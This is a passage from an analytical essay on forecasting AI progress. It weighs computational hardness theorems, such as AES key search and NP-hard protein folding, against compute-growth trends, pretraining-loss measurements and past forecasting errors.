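Known plaintexts are message blocks that an attacker has in both original and encrypted form, such as the standard opening of a file. Two such blocks are enough to identify an AES-128 key, because the chance that any wrong key fits both is about 1 in 2^128. The only difficulty is the computation needed to find the key. Every answer in the AES row favours the defender.

The forecaster should therefore consider what could bypass the search. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system has a 1% chance of finding a practical mathematical shortcut for breaking AES by some date, and a 20% chance of getting a particular product's key through a leak or a bad random-number generator. The forecast is then 1% for "AI breaks AES" but about 21% for "AI reads this product's messages". Forecasts for two questions that sound alike can easily differ this much.

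NumPy's generator also has a 128-bit state, but a published attack can break it for at most about $1,000 if a processor-hour costs five cents. Passing statistical tests is weak evidence of security. Tao and Barkeshli note that generators of this family can pass BigCrush, a demanding set of such tests, with a state of only 49 bits. Anyone who knows the constants of a 49-bit version can try every state in six and a half days, at a billion states per second. An AI agent that can read the attack on the full-size generator and run code should be able to carry it out, while a network trained only on raw outputs may never learn to break the generator. A forecast about this generator has to specify which kind of system it covers.

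Multiplying "in one pass" means writing the answer without any working. A small change at the right-hand end of a number can change the first digit of the product. For example, 3,333 × 3 is 9,999, but 3,334 × 3 is 10,002. A model that writes from left to right therefore has to work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. Its computation per digit is limited, so accuracy should eventually fall as the numbers get longer.

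The answer doesn't depend on a secret, however. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can get part of the answer right. Developers can also supply worked steps in training and then gradually remove them. Measured accuracy on numbers of several lengths is the best guide to this ability. The ability has little practical importance, because a model that is allowed to write out its working or use a calculator doesn't need it.

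A forecast of whether a new signature scheme will be broken concerns its public design, not its random keys. A security proof shows that the scheme is safe if some assumption holds, so using the proof as evidence for that assumption would be circular. Past failures are better evidence. SIKE and HAWK were both broken after years of expert review, so forecasters should assign a substantial probability of failure to a young scheme with unusual structure. They should lower that probability as more capable people and AI systems try to break the scheme without success and publish what they tried.

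Protein structure prediction is the opposite of the AES case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In the 1990s theorists proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is NP-hard even in a simplified model, where the chain lies on a grid and each unit either repels water or doesn't. Yet in a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them.

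The proof concerns the worst possible chains, and natural proteins are a very unusual sample. Evolution has mostly kept proteins that fold well, because one that could not fold reliably would be little use to an organism. There was also a lot of data to learn from. Experimenters had already measured well over 100,000 structures, and related proteins in different species give further clues, because two units that touch in the folded shape often mutate together. A predicted structure can also be partly right. A forecaster who treated NP-hardness as a barrier would have been wrong about protein structure prediction, one of the best-known successes of machine learning.

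### Security levels in training runs

Size is the easiest of the five answers to turn into a date. The research group Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 2^88.7. It estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold.

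To convert a security level of b bits into years of growth, divide 2^b by the size of the largest run, and count how many times one must multiply by five to make up the difference:

years = ln(2^b / (5 × 10^26)) / ln 5.

For 128 bits, the shortfall is a factor of 6.8 × 10^11, which would take about 17 years of growth to close. It would take nearly 20 years at fourfold annual growth and about 15 at sixfold.

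| Security level | Compared with the largest known run | Years of fivefold growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 27 million such attacks would fit into it | 0 |
| 80 bits | 400 would fit | 0 |
| 90 bits | 2.5 times too big | 0.6 |
| 100 bits | 2,500 times too big | 4.9 |
| 112 bits | 10 million times too big | 10 |
| 128 bits | 680 billion times too big | 17 |
| 256 bits | 2.3 × 10^50 times too big | 72 |

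Each year of fivefold growth in compute raises the security level that can be broken by only 2.3 bits. A scheme with 90-bit security is just out of reach today and could be broken within seven months, while a 128-bit version of the same scheme would last until about 2042. On a task whose compute requirement grows as the cube of its size, the same growth would let a developer handle problems 71% larger each year.

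Seventeen years may sound alarmingly short for a cipher that is supposed to be unbreakable, but the calculation is generous to the attacker. It counts one trial key as one arithmetic operation. If a trial takes a thousand, the wait rises to about 21 years. (If some company has secretly completed a run ten times the size of Grok 4, it falls by about 17 months.)

The growth also can't continue for that long. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI (2026). After 17 years at that rate, a run that costs $100 million today would cost about $160 quadrillion, more than a thousand times the world's annual output. Energy is another obstacle. Current AI chips perform roughly a trillion operations per joule, so 2^128 operations would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a second, or as much as humanity would use in half a million years at the present rate.

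Growth may slow much sooner. Part of it has come from training runs getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, and the 17 years would become 21. The leading companies have also increased their computing power by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production, and the industry already invests close to $1 trillion a year. Even if the fivefold trend lasts until 2030, the largest run will reach only about 2^100 operations, 200 million times fewer than needed.

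More computing power alone is therefore very unlikely to break AES-128 in the next couple of decades. A forecast that AI will break it assumes that somebody will find a better method, and methods improve in jumps. For example, the attack on HAWK-256, which took a model 60 hours of work, removed 26 bits of security. That is equivalent to about 11 years of fivefold annual growth in computing power.

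Whether a larger version survives such a jump depends on the kind of improvement. If a new attack on a 128-bit cipher saved a fixed 26 bits, 102 bits would remain, nearly six years beyond the largest known run. If the attack halved the exponent, only 64 would remain, and the cipher would already be within reach. A forecaster who hears of a new attack should ask how the saving changes with key length.

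For RSA and elliptic curves, published security levels may now be too high, given the undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December.

For tasks that a model can learn from data, counting operations understates progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the training methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times. They measured performance on fairly easy tests at a budget of 10^19 operations, so the figures may not hold for the largest models. Forecasts about multiplication or proteins should still include gains like these, but forecasts about exhaustive key search should not, because cleaner text doesn't reduce the number of keys to try.

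### Falling loss and its unknown floor

Some forecasters follow pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements going back to GPT-3.5, a 2022 model (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure is log-perplexity, which is the average loss per token, calculated with natural logarithms (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

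Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for the evaluation group METR. The figures cover 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's codebase that was kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. This means the probability that a model typically gives to the correct token had been rising by 2% a year and is now rising by 17%.

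People disagree about the cause of the acceleration. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rate is partly catch-up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers the acceleration real, but mentions that the test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

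Extrapolating the loss curve requires knowing where it will level off, which nobody knows. Some of the remaining loss comes from structure that a better model could learn. The rest is a floor with several sources. Programmers make arbitrary choices, such as what to call a variable. Some text depends on facts that appear nowhere in the model's input or training data. Other tokens are fully determined by the preceding text but would take an infeasible amount of computation to predict. The curve shows only the sum of the learnable part and the floor. So although time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to any observer with limited computing time, has an exact definition, nobody can measure it for real text.

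Suppose a model's log-perplexity is 0.60 and falls by 0.156 a year. The decline could continue at that rate for more than three years if the floor is 0.10, but for less than eight months if the floor is 0.50. The curve so far might look the same in both cases. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the difficulties of using perplexity to set common limits on AI development.

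Cryptography probably accounts for little of the floor on the loss. If one token in a thousand of a codebase consisted of three random hexadecimal digits from a hash or an access key, these tokens would add only 0.008 to the log-perplexity, equivalent to less than three weeks of progress at the recent rate. No efficient model can noticeably reduce this part of the loss, so a rapid fall in the total isn't evidence that models are getting closer to predicting a secure cipher. A slowdown wouldn't show that models had reached a limit set by a hardness theorem either, because they might have run out of ordinary structure to learn.

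A lower bound on loss also doesn't limit how capable a model can become. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes a similar curve for Anthropic and writes that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers then train the model further, and may let it reason at length before it answers. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

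In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. He is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies' private models. If it does, capabilities would keep growing at about half speed even if pretraining loss stopped falling.

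Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how much loss can diverge from ability. A very capable model that could never write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to tokens that do occur. Even if we can forecast loss accurately, we still have the harder problem of predicting what models will be able to do at that loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear where on OpenAI's chart.

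### What pessimism has cost

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress far more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier predictions, including his own. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were more optimistic than most.

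Forecasts were furthest off on famous open problems. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems with a million-dollar prize. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

A hardness theorem could have made this mistake worse. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is NP-hard in general, so a forecaster might have concluded that research mathematics was beyond AI. Asking the five questions would have led to a different conclusion. Mathematics has no secret key, textbooks and papers are full of worked steps, computers can check formal proofs, and the hardness result concerns the worst possible statements, while mathematicians choose problems they have some hope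 of solving. A forecaster could not have predicted a breakthrough in 2026 from these answers, but would have had one less bad reason to rule it out.

The loss that developers use to train language models can also measure the penalty for trusting a false bound. It is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Todd gave 7% and lost 3.8 bits. A forecaster who treated NP-hardness as almost a proof of impossibility and gave 0.1% would have lost about 10 bits.

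Giving a supposedly impossible event a probability of 1% instead of 0.1% worsens the forecast's log score by only 0.013 bits if the event doesn't happen, and improves it by 3.3 bits if it does. So if more than about one in 250 such events happens, 1% is the better forecast for them. A forecaster should reserve probabilities far below 1% for claims such as "someone will find a random AES-128 key by exhaustive search before 2035", where the arithmetic leaves no plausible way to succeed. "Someone will find a serious weakness in AES before 2035" should get a higher probability, because it depends on what mathematicians and AI systems have yet to discover.

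Some pessimism was justified. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events those leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

### Why not ignore the theorems?

Given this record, a forecaster could reasonably ignore hardness theorems. They rarely concern abilities that anyone wants to forecast, and they describe what happens as problems grow without limit, while forecasts concern particular sizes. They rest on unproved assumptions, and AI systems refuted one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October. They also give people who already doubt AI an impressive-sounding reason to keep doubting it. Todd thinks his forecasts were too slow partly because he hedged between the older trend and the faster one that began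 in 2024. His forecasts would have been more accurate if he had followed only the faster trend.

This is good advice for most forecasts, and the five questions lead to the same conclusion. Programming, mathematics, science and office work involve no random secret, and people produce plenty of worked examples and partial feedback. The theorems should not lower a forecast for any of these at all.

Trends are a poor guide where partial success is impossible. Todd points out that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large on a logarithmic scale as a rise from 10% to 20%, so small early scores can be a useful warning. AES key recovery gives no such warning, because every model so far has scored zero and every later one will too, until somebody finds a shortcut or the key leaks. Extrapolating that trend would mean forecasting zero forever, with far too much confidence. Extrapolating from weakened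 ciphers causes the opposite error of predicting success too soon. If models broke five rounds of a cipher one year and seven the next, a straight line would put the full ten rounds less than two years away, although each extra round may multiply the work enormously.

The distinction also matters to anyone acting on a forecast. A bank that stores records for 30 years needs to know which systems to replace first, and it can't work that out from a general trend in AI ability. With the five questions, it can at least put them in order: keys from weak random-number generators first, then 1,024-bit RSA, then the remaining RSA and elliptic-curve systems, and AES-256 last.
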